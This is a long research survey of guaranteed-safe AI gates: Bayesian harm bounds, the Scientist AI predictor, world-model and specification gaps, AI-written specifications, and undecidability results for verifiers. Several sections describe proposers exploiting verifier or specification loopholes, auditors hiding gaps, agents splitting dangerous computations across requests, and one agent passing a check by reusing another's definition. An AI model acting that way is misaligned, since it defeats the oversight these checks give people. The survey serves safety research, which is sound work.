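Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, propose using the data to decide which models belong in a credal set. They imagine a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the evidence equally well. One member's theory is correct, but nobody knows whose. A majority vote on whether an action is harmful gives the wrong answer if that member is in the minority. Listening to the most pessimistic member avoids this, but in practice some members are much less credible than others. The verifier therefore considers each theory's *posterior probability*, which is its probability given the data.

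Their strongest result holds even when the data change over time and depend on earlier actions. The verifier ranks the theories from most to least probable. It keeps each theory whose probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. It then calculates the probability of harm from the proposed action under each remaining theory and uses the highest figure. If the true theory had probability p before any data came in, and α is less than δ × p, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true risk never exceeds the verifier's figure for any action.

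The proof relies on the fact that, under Bayesian updating, 1 divided by the probability of the true theory never rises on average as data come in. Bengio and colleagues compare this quantity to a share price that nobody can expect to profit from. The chance that such a price ever multiplies by 1/δ is at most δ, since otherwise buying the share and waiting would be profitable. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's probability never falls below δ × p. Because δ × p is more than α, the verifier then always keeps the true theory.

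For the delivery company, suppose p is 1% and the engineers want 95% confidence, so α must be below 0.0005. They choose 0.0004. Model B of the lane, with a probability of 0.05%, is just likely enough to stay under consideration, so the gate refuses the route with 24 trips, as it did with the credal set. If a driver goes down the lane and takes two minutes, model B becomes far less probable and drops out. The gate is therefore most cautious about streets where the company has the least data.

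The guarantee covers every action, even one that a proposer chose because the model was wrong about it. It holds no matter how the planner found its route, because the true theory is among those the verifier uses. This makes it better than an error rate measured in ordinary driving.

#### What the bound assumes

The guarantee holds only if the true theory is on the list and has a probability above zero. If no theory on the list tracks who is driving, the bound fails for the same reason the credal set does. Bengio and colleagues note that in that case, with independent data from a fixed source, the probabilities concentrate on the theories closest to the truth. But a theory that predicts ordinary days very well can still be wrong about a rare plan.

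The theories also depend on records for evidence of harm, and those records may be wrong. One theory may predict when a driver exceeds nine hours, while another may predict when the van's log shows more than nine hours. No data can separate the two while the logs work. With a small enough α, the verifier keeps both, so it can refuse the first plan that has a driver switch off the log. If such a plan gets through, the false records count as evidence for the wrong theory, the one about the log.

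Bengio and colleagues tested the method on a simulated gambling machine with ten levers. A lever's average payout depends on how many of its features are on a hidden list. If any payout exceeds a threshold, the machine explodes and the game ends, so the levers with the highest average payouts are also the most dangerous. The guardrail refused nearly every lever when α was close to zero, which made explosions rare but earnings low, and it refused so few when α was close to one that explosions were common. At intermediate values of α, it performed about as well as a guardrail that averages the theories.

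There are 1,024 possible hidden lists, all equally likely at the start, so 95% confidence requires α to be below about 0.00005. The proven guarantee therefore applies at values of α where the guardrail is least useful. The player also chose levers by their expected payout, so the experiment didn't test how the method performs against a player that looks for mistakes in the guardrail.

Exact posterior probabilities take too much computation for a realistic set of theories, so Bengio and colleagues expect to train a neural network to estimate them. The theorem doesn't cover that network's errors, and action selection can exploit them just as it can exploit errors in a world model. The researchers list this as an open problem and ask how to ensure that the agent proposing actions "has not learned to find loopholes in the risk estimator".

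### LawZero's honest predictor

LawZero, a nonprofit where Bengio is scientific director, is trying to build such an estimator. Bengio and colleagues proposed the design, Scientist AI, in 2025, and LawZero expects to use it as a guardrail for AI agents, according to its *Research* page. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a generator that produces ideas and a neutral estimator that assesses them, which resembles a proposer and a verifier.

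A learned estimator might develop its own goals and understate harm to further them. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) try to show in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* that this is unlikely. Their predictor learns from text that separates "someone claimed X" from "X is true", so that it explains human goals instead of adopting them. Training never rewards it for the effects of its predictions. A guardrail withholds an answer if the predictor estimates that releasing it would raise the probability of harm by more than a set amount.

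Their central theorem says that the probability of training producing a dangerous predictor is at most C × R. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any given level of training error before training begins, and C is the most that training can multiply such a share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. They argue that R is tiny because serious harm would require the predictor to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many queries, and that C is small because nothing in the training favours those rare predictors. However, the theorem assumes a limit on C, and they give no measured value for either number.

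This argument concerns hidden aims and doesn't close the model gap. The guarantee is relative to the Bayesian posterior, and the 2026 paper leaves open whether the data contain enough information for that posterior to identify the relevant hazards. The paper also excludes adversarial queries, which is a serious omission if the predictor is to be used in a gate. It compares a coordinated set of errors to a needle in a haystack, which training cannot reliably find without a signal that it is getting closer. A proposer that learns from the guardrail's verdicts has such a signal, and it can also coordinate the errors itself by choosing which plans to submit.

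The paper's accuracy claim has a similar weakness. With enough training, overconfident predictions become rare among the queries the predictor receives in use, but a few may remain, and a strong search can find them. Bengio told the careers organization 80,000 Hours that the same mathematics can be used to construct an agent with guarantees of this kind, but the 2026 proof doesn't cover agents built on the predictor.

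### Are adequate world models out of reach?

Every method so far needs the set of models to include the truth or a cautious approximation of it. Dickson argues that nobody will soon build such a set for most of the AI threats people care about. To prove that a new virus is harmless, for example, a verifier would need to simulate its effects on a human body over several years. A leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, deliberately simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds compares asking for such a proof to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

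Even a perfect simulator would need data about the initial state of the system it simulates. Dickson points to a 1.4-petabyte map of about one millionth of a human brain, which Google's scientists finished in 2024. The effects of misinformation are even harder to simulate, because nobody can tell in advance who will read a chatbot's answer or what they will do with it. A reader of davidad's plan who has years of experience in quantum chemistry said that simulating a cube of material one nanometre across can take days on hundreds of processor cores.

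Dickson also doubts that AI will help in time, because human experts have already spent millions of hours on these modelling problems and the first general AI systems would only match such experts. This is the weakest part of the argument, given how quickly AI has advanced since 2024. The point about data is stronger, because better reasoning can extract more from existing measurements but can't replace missing ones.

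#### Replies from supporters

One reply to Dickson is that the question is unnecessarily hard. A commenter on the article points out that Dalrymple and colleagues suggest DNA synthesizers that provably cannot make *certain* pathogens. This requires a model of the machine and a list of forbidden sequences, but no model of the human body. The reply works for known pathogens, but the difficulty is then in writing the list, which will omit any pathogen nobody has thought of.

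Omohundro replied to Dickson that engineers can design new systems to be verifiable, so they needn't verify existing ones. This works well for computer hardware and software, but less well for an AI system that acts on people, markets or living cells, which engineers didn't design.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model can include its own uncertainty, and that a proof from an uncertain model will give a suitably weaker guarantee. This is right for uncertainty that the model represents, such as the unknown travel time on the causeway, but the guarantee doesn't weaken to account for a variable that everyone forgot to include.

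Their most interesting argument is that if AI can cause the worst loss-of-control scenarios, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. In those scenarios, an AI system reliably carries out complicated plans, which it could only do if it could predict their effects.

That is good evidence against the claim that the world is too chaotic for anyone to model, but weaker evidence that a gate can have the model it needs. The AI system's knowledge may be spread across a neural network in a form that people can't audit, which would put it at level 1. The system can also adjust as it goes, so it may succeed without predicting everything in advance. Most importantly, its predictions have to be accurate only for the plan it carries out, whereas the gate's model has to be accurate for every plan the gate might approve.

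Dalrymple and colleagues also build on their point that every safety strategy rests on beliefs about the world. They argue that if no model is good enough to ensure that a system is safe, presumably nothing else can ensure it either. This is a fair answer to critics who offer a rival guarantee, but Dickson offers none, and expects formal methods to keep improving software and driverless cars without ever proving that a car won't crash.

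The two sides agree most about bounded engineering problems. A battery or an aircraft has a few important variables, plentiful data and a physical theory that engineers have tested for decades, so a cautious set of models can reflect the real uncertainty and still be useful. They disagree most about general-purpose AI, where the proposer would also be strongest.

### Checking the model while the plan runs

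A monitor and a backup controller, like those in the battery example, can limit the damage when a search has chosen a plan that exploits a modelling error. In the old-town lane, the first trip takes fifteen minutes instead of two. A monitor that compares each trip's actual time with its predicted time can stop the plan after that trip, so the company loses only thirteen minutes.

Monitoring can also detect the optimizer's curse if it compares predictions with results for the plans the proposer selected. If the planner's routes are predicted to average 8 hours 43 minutes but actually average 9 hours 15 minutes, a few days of records will show the gap. The company's overall records might not, because the map is right on average. As with the battery simulations, the engineers would need about 3,000 error-free steps, all from selected plans, to be 95% confident that ε is below 0.001. They would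 have to start again whenever they installed a stronger planner, since it might find errors that the old one missed.

The model describes the machinery as well as its surroundings, and its description of the machinery needs checking too. Dickson argues that any proof about a physical device requires continual, intensive inspection, because the owner has to know that the real device matches the one described in the proof. Someone using a chatbot over the internet can't check this.

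Run-time checks work best when an error shows up early, in something the monitor measures, and while people can still reverse the damage. The lane case meets all three conditions, but the error in the plan to move drivers between vans would not show up in anything the monitor measures. Every van would leave and return when the model predicted, so the monitor would not detect that one driver had spent twelve hours at the wheel.

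## Who writes the specification, and how are its gaps found?

The plan that kept one driver at the wheel for twelve hours had a valid proof, and a better verifier would have approved it too, because the mistake was in the specification people had written before the search began. As computers check more of the proofs, a larger share of the remaining failures will be of this kind. Ammann accepts this in the 2026 revision of the Safeguarded AI thesis, where trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people then have to understand and audit.

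### Levels of specification

Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications, as they do world models and verifiers, by how much safety each kind would provide if someone succeeded in producing it:

| Level | Specification |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 1 | Human judges rate the system's safety by intuition |
| 2 | A text in ordinary language, which a black-box AI system interprets |
| 3 | Hand-written formal rules for limited properties that are fairly easy to express |
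| 4 | Formal logic at the top level, with neural networks that decide what some human concepts refer to |
| 5 | Formal parts that AI systems write and people audit, combined into a whole |
| 6 | Hand-written formal rules for comprehensive safety properties |
| 7 | A complete account of everything people might want, in every context |

Level 3 is ordinary engineering. The delivery company can write its rule on driving time as hours(d, t) ≤ 9 for every driver d and every day t. Each term refers to something the company can measure, and a driver and a programmer would read it much the same way. Engineers who design controllers for robots and drones routinely write rules like this.

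A word like "harm" is much harder to handle. Suppose a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Whether telling someone to stop taking a medicine is harmful depends on who follows the advice and what illnesses they have, so applying the rule requires a very detailed world model. The rule could instead forbid advice that the chatbot *believes* to be harmful, but the verifier would then need a reliable way to read beliefs out of a neural network. People also disagree about whether some outcomes are harmful, and even a perfect world model would not resolve those disagreements.

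At level 4, a neural network would decide what counts as harm. The proof would then be about the network's judgement, and a strong search would favour plans that the network misjudges. Dalrymple and colleagues point out a different problem with learning the specification from people's choices, which is that most kinds of data fit many different sets of preferences, however much data there is. They are more hopeful about specifying a whole system instead of its parts. For example, we can formally state that a car must not hit a pedestrian, even though nobody can formally define what it means to recognize one correctly.

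### Finding gaps before a plan exploits them

One method is to run the search early, before anyone acts on the result. davidad's 2022 design includes *elicitors*, AI services that help people express their wishes in the formal language of the world model. Some elicitors would generate outcomes that satisfy the current specification but people would probably reject. At the delivery company, an elicitor might produce the plan in which drivers throw parcels over garden walls. Someone would object, and the company would add a limit on breakages. Similar services would look for outcomes that the world model allows but people would find very surprising, such as a van crossing the old town in two minutes.

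An elicitor can search directly for outcomes that people would hate, whereas an honest proposer comes across them only when they raise its score. But the elicitor has to predict what people would hate, and it may search less thoroughly than the proposer. If finding a gap takes a billion tries, an elicitor that makes a million will probably miss it.

Another method is to compare rival specifications. Suppose one team limits driving to nine hours in any calendar day, and another to nine hours in any 24-hour period. A solver can look for a schedule that satisfies one rule and breaks the other. It might find one in which a driver drives from three in the afternoon until nine the next morning, which is nine hours on each calendar day but eighteen hours in a row. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using AI systems to generate such cases. The comparison doesn't establish which rule is right, but it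 gives people a specific question they can answer.

Programmers can also check specifications mechanically. *Containment Verification* (2026) uses two such checks. The first detects *vacuous* specifications, which are true of any program, by removing the substance from a proof and confirming that verification then fails. The second detects specifications that are true even of a deliberately unsafe program, by introducing a plausible error and confirming that verification fails.

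*Mutation testing* extends this to many small errors. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) takes a correct program and makes up to five altered copies, for example by swapping plus for minus or "and" for "or". If that isn't enough, a language model adds subtler bugs, such as counting one step too far. A good specification should reject the wrong results that these copies produce.

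*Intent-Based Mutation Testing* (2026) alters a program's purpose instead of its code, and has a language model write programs for the altered purpose. Ordinary code changes don't cover 55% of the resulting variants. This method is especially relevant to a gate, because a powerful proposer is more likely to submit a plan that competently achieves something slightly different from what people wanted than to make a simple error such as swapping plus and minus.

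### One round of gap-finding

A two-line specification is enough to try some of these methods. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, discusses one that the language model GPT-4 wrote for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. If the lists are a and b, the specification is:

- Every element of the result is in both a and b.
- No element appears twice in the result.

Expert reviewers had rated this specification "strong". We can test it with a = [1, 2, 3] and b = [2, 3, 4]. The right answer is [2, 3], and the other results in the table are altered versions of it.

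| Result | Is it right? | Does it meet the specification? |
|---|---|---|
| [2, 3] | Yes | Yes |
| [2, 3, 4] | No | No, because 4 is not in a |
| [2, 2, 3] | No | No, because 2 appears twice |
| [2] | No | Yes |
| [ ] | No | Yes |

The specification rules out two of the wrong answers but permits the other two. A program that always returns an empty list would satisfy it for every input. Because that program is also about as fast as a program can be, a proposer that gains points for speed would submit it, with a very short, valid proof.

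The fix is to also require that every element that is in both a and b be in the result, which rules out [2] and the empty list. An automated check found this gap, which the experts had missed. Across the whole set of specifications, it also found three that reviewers had mislabelled and two with copying errors.

The repaired specification still permits [3, 2], which has the right elements in a different order. This is a gap if the user cares about the order, and no solver can determine whether they do. Lahiri's central point is that only the user can say whether a specification is correct.

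TiCoder, which Lahiri helped develop, therefore shows users examples to accept or reject. It might show [2, 2] as the output for [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3]. A user who rejects that output has confirmed the specification's second line without reading it. In a study of 15 professional developers, TiCoder raised the share of correct judgements about AI-written code from 40% to 84%. The study was small, but it suggests that people who struggle with formal statements can still help correct them if someone turns the statements into examples.

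### How well AI systems write specifications

Lahiri uses the term *intent formalization* for translating informal wishes into specifications that a computer can check. Safeguarded AI needed a lot of this work, and Dalrymple wanted frontier models to help with it.

In *Verus-SpecGym*, Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026) asked AI models to write specifications for 581 programming competition problems. They tested the specifications on the competitions' official cases and on cases that competitors wrote to break each other's programs. The best model's specifications passed every test on 77.8% of the problems, and those of other leading models did so on 51% to 58%. Some specifications accepted wrong answers, rejected right ones, or omitted assumptions about the input. Models often failed to write correct specifications for problems they could write correct programs for.

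A single specification can be too weak in one place and too strong in another. *Spec-Harness* (2026) gives the example of an AI-written specification for a program that swaps lowercase and uppercase letters. For a lowercase letter, the specification requires only that the result be some uppercase letter, so a program that turns every lowercase letter into Q would pass. It also excludes inputs such as "+", which the program should leave unchanged. This restriction is too strong because the proof then covers nothing the program does with those inputs.

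Specifications are harder to write for real software than for competition problems. In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.8 to write specifications for the fixes to 500 real software issues. Three AI auditors then attacked each specification, for example by trying to build a wrong program that the verifier would still approve. Only 56% of the specifications survived.

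The auditors found that about 4% of specifications covered a function but still allowed a wrong version of it. Far more often, in 42.5% of cases, the specification left out part of the behaviour that the issue called for. The delivery company made the same mistake when it specified addresses and hours but not breakages. A verifier can't detect such an omission, because every line of the specification may be correct.

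Ma and colleagues also found that the model resolved 85% of the issues without a specification and about 95% when they supplied a correct one. When the model wrote its own, it did no better than without one. Writing the specification was therefore harder than writing the program or the proof.

The 56% figure may be slightly generous. Agarwal and colleagues found that AI judges that assess specifications miss 26% of the failures that show up in tests, although Ma's auditors could also run programs through the verifier. *CodeSpecBench* (2026) reports a human audit of 50 AI-written specifications that had passed automatic checks, 12% of which were weak or partial. Models released since these studies probably do better. But software is a favourable case, because researchers can compare a specification with a program that is known to work, whereas no such reference exists for a specification of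 "harm".

### Shared blind spots

If one AI system writes the specification, another audits it and a third searches for plans, they may have learned from similar data and may overlook the same things. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes experiments in which models from four families reviewed code with planted errors. Every model caught the standard mistakes at the edges of a range, but none caught the violation of a rule about medical codes for the causes of injuries. On aircraft fuel reserves, models confidently endorsed the wrong convention. The experiments were small, so they show that shared blind spots exist but not how common they are.

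Shared blind spots greatly reduce the value of extra auditors. Suppose that each of three AI auditors misses 10% of the gaps in a specification. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss only 0.1% of the gaps. But if half of the gaps that each one misses are invisible to every model, about 5% will remain, and a hundred more auditors of the same kind would hardly reduce that figure. Even if the proposer has the same blind spots, it can still exploit these gaps, because a search that tries many plans and keeps the highest-scoring ones can exploit a gap without recognizing it.

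Voting has the same weakness. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a task for which a model wrote 30 specifications. Eight of them made the same mistake and only five were correct, so the vote selected a wrong specification.

Their remedy is to make the model express the same intention in two artificial languages. The languages structure ideas differently, so the model can't easily repeat its first attempt in the second. They accept a specification only if a solver proves that the two versions mean the same thing. On one benchmark, the proportion of accepted specifications that were correct was 12% higher than with the best alternative they tried, and on another it was 42.9% higher.

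Agreement between two versions is good evidence only if they are independent. Maji (2026), in *When Verification Is Not Agreement*, had one AI agent turn the entry rules of clinical trials into a specification and another write a program to match. When both agents received the same list of facts that a program had already extracted, 50 of 52 documents passed at the first attempt. This proved very little, because the agents had no opportunity to interpret the text differently.

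When each agent read the original text, two copies of the same model agreed on 59.3% of the documents. The strongest pair of models agreed on only 34.4%, and most of their failures were direct contradictions. Some of this disagreement may come from the instructions, which told one agent to read the rules literally and the other to consider what the doctors meant. In one case with a weaker model, the second agent passed the verifier's check by calling the first agent's definition instead of writing its own, and Maji discovered this only by inspecting the code.

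### What human reviewers can check

Human reviewers have to decide whether a specification is good enough, and they have limits too. A commenter on davidad's post asked why anyone would use a formal specification when people are bad at evaluating formal statements of even a few hundred lines. davidad replied that people's informal judgements are inconsistent, and that written laws have done a lot to reduce bad behaviour. He hoped that the best formal descriptions would be surprisingly short, and pointed out that at least three people have reviewed each of the several billion lines of Google's code.

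The comparison with Google is not very reassuring, because engineers also run that code and millions of users notice when it fails. People can't test a specification meant to prevent catastrophe in the same way. The experts who rated the list specification "strong" overlooked the empty list, even though they had only two lines to read.

AI systems can correct some human errors. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that AI agents flagged 80 reference entries in CLEVER, a benchmark for verified programs. CLEVER's creators reviewed and accepted every finding. davidad expected AI assistants to help reviewers, but warned that reading an assistant's explanation is no substitute for understanding the specification itself.

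An auditor might also have a reason to hide a gap, for instance if it is a copy of the proposer and has the same aims. Tegmark and Omohundro's argument for trusting proofs from an untrusted system applies to the auditor only when it finds a bad program that meets the specification, because people can then check the program themselves. If the auditor reports that it found nothing, people have to rely on its ability and honesty, so the report is weak evidence that no gap exists.

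Ammann hopes tools will point reviewers to edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions, so that a small team could supervise a much larger number of AI agents. But the 2026 thesis says that how much people can gain from AI "still depends on how aligned and reliable these systems are", and it leaves open whether frontier models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030. This is a significant concession for a design meant to work with untrusted AI, because people may still have to trust the systems that help them write the specification.

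### Revising the specification

Short approval periods give people regular chances to close gaps. If a customer complains about broken parcels on Monday, the company can add a limit on breakages before it approves Tuesday's plan.

Revisions can also introduce mistakes. In *Fidelity Probes for Specification–Code Alignment* (2026), an expert checked 30 edits to a specification and found that five introduced incorrect claims. At that rate, ten edits have about an 84% chance of adding at least one error. The company should therefore repeat its earlier checks after every change. It should also keep every plan that people have rejected and confirm that the new specification still excludes it.

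A change to the world model can require a change to the specification. If the company's engineers start to model drivers separately from vans, a limit on each van's hours has to become a limit on each driver's hours. In davidad's design, a system records who has reviewed each part of the specification, and people would have to update the specification whenever the underlying model changed.

This works only for harms that people notice and recover from. If a gap in the specification permits an irreversible catastrophe, people have to find that gap before the first approval.

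### Who should set the acceptable risk?

Even a specification without gaps includes a risk limit that somebody had to choose. The delivery company allows a one in a thousand chance that a driver exceeds nine hours. It makes more money if this risk limit is looser, but its drivers and other road users bear most of the danger. It shouldn't set the limit alone, just as a factory shouldn't set its own pollution limits.

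The definition of GS AI leaves this decision to society without specifying how society should make it. In October 2024 Dalrymple invited economists, lawyers and social and political scientists to work on the problem, with £3.4 million for two to six teams. Some would develop ways for representative groups to deliberate about specifications and risk limits. Others would study bargaining rules for when the groups' aims or attitudes to risk can't be reconciled.

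The call also proposed adapting *societal risk curves*, which regulators use for nuclear power and aviation. Such a curve sets the highest acceptable frequency of accidents that kill at least a given number of people. For example, a public might accept one accident that kills ten or more people every thousand years, but one that kills a thousand or more only every million years. A single limit can't make this distinction. The harm formula in Dalrymple's 2024 thesis, for example, counts a future in which the AI controller injures one person the same as one in which it injures a million.

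The people who bear the risk, or their representatives, could reasonably choose the limits, while engineers write the formal rules and AI systems search for gaps. Drivers, customers and residents can take part without reading logic, by looking at the schedules and accidents that a draft specification permits and saying which ones they reject, much as TiCoder's users do with examples. Ammann wants a specification that affected publics "would endorse on reflection". This would require showing them the worst outcomes it allows as well as the typical ones, and telling them that a planner may use up its whole risk allowance.

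## What can no verifier decide, and what does refusal cost?

Even if the specification has no gaps and the world model has no errors, there are some plans for which no verifier can determine whether they meet the specification, however powerful its computer. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, proves this for a setting much like a gated AI system, in which an AI assistant writes programs and a gatekeeper reads the code to decide whether each one may run.

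### A plan that no gate can judge

Suppose the only rule is that a program must never open a certain safe. The assistant submits a program that amounts to "solve this puzzle, then open the safe". If the puzzle has a solution, the program eventually finds it and opens the safe. If it has none, the program searches forever and never opens the safe. The gatekeeper therefore can't tell whether the program breaks the rule without knowing whether the puzzle has a solution.

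One such puzzle is to find an even number above two that is not the sum of two primes. According to Goldbach's conjecture, no such number exists. Mathematicians have found none below 4 × 10¹⁸, but nobody has proved the conjecture. A short program that searches for such a number and opens the safe if it finds one is harmless if the conjecture is true, but a gate that requires a proof of safety can't approve the program until somebody proves the conjecture.

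No method can settle every puzzle of this kind, though a better mathematician might settle this one. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop. If such a procedure existed, a programmer could write a program that applies it to the program's own code, then runs forever if the answer is "stops" and stops if the answer is "runs forever". The procedure would be wrong about that program. The puzzle in front of the safe can be "wait until this other program stops", so a gate that could judge every such plan could also tell whether any program stops, which Turing showed is impossible.

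The difficulty affects only the "safe" verdict. Anyone can confirm that a program is unsafe by running it until it opens the safe, but a thousand steps without incident don't prove that the program won't open it on the next. Many safe programs can still be proved safe, such as any program that contains no instruction to open the safe. Pérez-Acle rules out only a system of checkable certificates that covers *every* safe program.

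The proof also shows how to build a safe program that a given sound gate can never approve. The program searches for a certificate that would make the gate approve it, and opens the safe if it finds one. A sound gate can't accept any such certificate, because the program would then find it and open the safe. The search therefore never succeeds, and the program is harmless. It is only slightly longer than the gate's code.

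Some rules are harder still because people can't, in general, confirm either compliance or violation. One example is a rule that every customer must eventually get an answer. Answering one customer today doesn't guarantee that the next will get an answer, and a customer who is still waiting may get one tomorrow. Another example is a confidentiality rule that a program's published output must not depend on a secret.

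### What a time limit changes

A time limit makes all of these rules decidable. If a program may run for at most an hour, the gatekeeper can run it for an hour in a sandbox, where its actions have no outside effect, and see what it does. But Pérez-Acle also proves that no check can be right about every program and always be much faster than running it. If a check were that fast, a program could run a copy of the gatekeeper on its own code and still have time to do the opposite of what the gatekeeper predicted.

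Pérez-Acle tried this on eight simple gatekeepers, with limits of 8 to 1,024 steps. The one that simulated each program for the whole period was always right. Each of the other seven was wrong, at every limit, about the program written to defeat it. These seven included one that simulated half the period and one that searched the code for the forbidden instruction.

Real computers have finite memory, so checking every state of a program would settle whether it is safe. But a program with just 100 bits of memory can have up to 2¹⁰⁰ states, and checking that many at a billion per second would take about 40 trillion years. Tegmark and Omohundro argue that if a finite system has no proof of safety, there must be a way to violate it, which a powerful AI may find. That is correct, but a gate can detect only that no proof was found in time, not that none exists, and many safe plans also have no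 proof that can be found in time.

### How often ordinary programs cause trouble

These programs are artificial. To see how often the problem arises by chance, Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs for a simple simulated computer, 200,000 at each even length from 4 to 24 instructions. A test ran each program for a fixed number of steps and approved those that had not performed the forbidden operation by then. About 1.6% of all the programs were unsafe.

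An eight-step test caught every unsafe program of four instructions but wrongly approved 30.2% of the unsafe programs of 24 instructions, the longest tested. The error rate for those longest programs fell to 2.9% with 16 steps and 0.2% with 32. Across all lengths, the test missed two unsafe programs at 64 steps and none at 128 or more.

A similar test of confidentiality made errors that more time did not remove. From 64 steps upwards, it rejected between 0.03% and 0.37% of compliant programs, depending on their length. Pérez-Acle examined the errors at 1,024 and 4,096 steps and found that every one was a program that publishes the same endless sequence whatever the secret, but at a speed that depends on the secret. The test rejects these programs because, whenever it stops, a run with one secret has published more of the sequence than a run with another.

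Random programs that misbehave usually do so early, so a short test catches nearly all of them. This suggests that testing works well against accidental misbehavior, but it is much weaker evidence that testing works against an untrusted proposer, which can learn that the test lasts 128 steps and submit a program that misbehaves at step 129.

### The same limit for AI agents

Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, apply this kind of reasoning to AI agents that write programs, run them and read the results. A guardrail checks each program before it runs. They count a program as dangerous if it behaves exactly like some known dangerous program, even if its code is different. They prove that no guardrail can be both sound and complete, using Rice's theorem, which extends Turing's result from whether programs stop to every non-trivial property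 of what they compute.

A blacklist of dangerous programs fails because there are infinitely many ways to write the same program. A whitelist of approved tools fails if it includes an interpreter, because the agent can give the interpreter a dangerous program as data and have it run. Limits on memory and running time make the verification problem decidable, but it can still be PSPACE-complete, which means it has no known fast solution.

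Approving agents separately isn't enough either. Suppose one agent only sends the number 7, and another runs a dangerous program if it receives a 7. Each is harmless alone, but together they run the dangerous program. Agents can also divide a dangerous computation so that no single request matches it. A gate that judges one proposal at a time would have to see the other agents' requests to detect this.

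The paper's title claims more than its theorems prove. The theorems show that no method works for all agents, but particular agents might still be verifiable. The paper's definition of a certification method allows one that is never wrong but must miss some safe agents. Its definition of danger is also narrow, since a program that differs from the dangerous one on a single input no longer counts as equivalent. Franco and Gershenson acknowledge this, but reply that it makes the real problem harder because there are infinitely many dangerous patterns to block.

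### What refusal costs

Neither paper rules out a sound gate, only one that is also complete. Pérez-Acle describes what remains possible. Let P be all the safe plans, O the plans that the gate is obliged to approve, and A the plans that it does approve. The gate does its job if

O ⊆ A ⊆ P

This requires a machine-checkable set A that contains everything the gate must admit and nothing it must refuse. Whether the gate approves other safe plans doesn't matter for safety, but it may matter a great deal for usefulness. Pérez-Acle measured the loss for the crudest such set, which contains only machines with no forbidden operation anywhere. It included 71.9% of all possible safe machines with three states and 47.3% of those with five.

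Millions of computers already run a gate of this kind. Linux lets users load small programs, called eBPF programs, into the kernel, the core of the operating system, but a verifier must first prove that each one is safe. *Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) describes a safe program that the verifier rejects. The program writes u bytes of data into an 800-byte space, then writes more data into the remaining 800 − u bytes, so the second write can never go past byte 800. But the verifier tracks the second write's starting point and length separately, each as a range from 0 to 800. It therefore calculates that the write might reach byte 1,600, and rejects the program.

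Refusals like this take up programmers' time. *Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex* (2025) examined 72 changes that developers had made to eBPF programs to satisfy the verifier. All 72 original programs were safe. The most common remedy, in 27 cases, was to break up a program that was too large or complex for the verifier, and the developers of one caching system had to split it into seven programs. The error messages often don't help much. *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections* (2026) explains that they name the instruction where verification stopped, although the program may have lost the necessary proof much earlier.

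The loss from refusal could be larger for a powerful AI system, because its most valuable plans may be the unfamiliar ones that are hardest to prove safe. A company that loses too much this way will be tempted to loosen the specification or bypass the verifier.

### Is the push towards provable plans useful?

A proposer rewarded for approval will learn to submit plans that are easy to prove safe. This might work as mild optimization if provable plans were also modest.

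A program that is easy to verify usually has short loops and few hidden dependencies, and people can often read it. Its behaviour can't depend on a puzzle that nobody can solve. If the danger is that an untrusted system will hide a harmful action inside a complicated computation, requiring simple proofs removes many of the ways it could do so.

But a plan can be easy to verify and still be bad. The delivery company's plan to throw parcels over garden walls has at least as simple a proof as a decent plan, because drivers who never wait at a door have more predictable hours. The program that always returned an empty list was easier to verify than one that did the job. There is often less to prove about a plan that ignores whatever the specification leaves out, so the push towards easy proofs can make the redirection worse.

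A system that is simple for the verifier may not be simple for people. Seven linked programs may each pass a check that a single program would fail, but a reviewer then has to understand how the seven work together.

The push toward simple plans also fades as proof search improves. Cai and colleagues report that when users may attach their own proofs, the kernel can accept thousands of safe eBPF programs that it used to reject. For the 800-byte example, a proof of 33 steps is enough. This makes the gate more useful, but any mildness that came from weak proof search disappears as the AI behind the gate gets stronger, so designers who want simple plans should require them explicitly.

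### Restricting the plans or the rule

Designers can avoid the impossibility theorems by restricting the language in which the proposer writes plans. The theorems assume a language that can express any computation, with no limit on running time. The delivery company already avoids them because its plans are finite lists of stops. The eBPF verifier avoids them by refusing programs with unbounded loops. According to *SafeBPF* (2024), it also refuses programs above 4,096 instructions from ordinary users and above a million from privileged ones. The cryptocurrency network Ethereum instead gives each transaction a computation budget, called gas.

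Pérez-Acle's results also suggest, as a precaution, keeping plans small compared with the verifier. A verifier that is right about every plan with a given amount of memory must use roughly that much memory or more. A plan with much less memory than the verifier can't run a copy of the verifier and contradict its verdict.

Designers can also change the rule. They can make a plan's approval cover four hours instead of forever, or they can require something that a finite record can establish. No finite record can establish that a system "never makes an improper payment", but people can confirm that it "gets a signed approval before its first payment" as soon as the approval arrives. However, the second rule doesn't cover later payments, and rules that people can confirm in this way tend to guarantee less.

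All these restrictions suit narrow tasks best. A list of stops is enough to direct vans, but an AI system that develops software needs a general programming language, and even one interpreter among its tools brings back the original problem.

### Proving things about the software around the AI

*Containment Verification* instead proves properties of the ordinary software between an AI agent and the outside world. The AI can act only by choosing from a fixed set of action types, such as reading a file or calling a tool. The proof assumes that the AI might return any of these actions with any details filled in. It therefore doesn't depend on predicting what the AI will do, and it holds even if the AI is brilliant and hostile.

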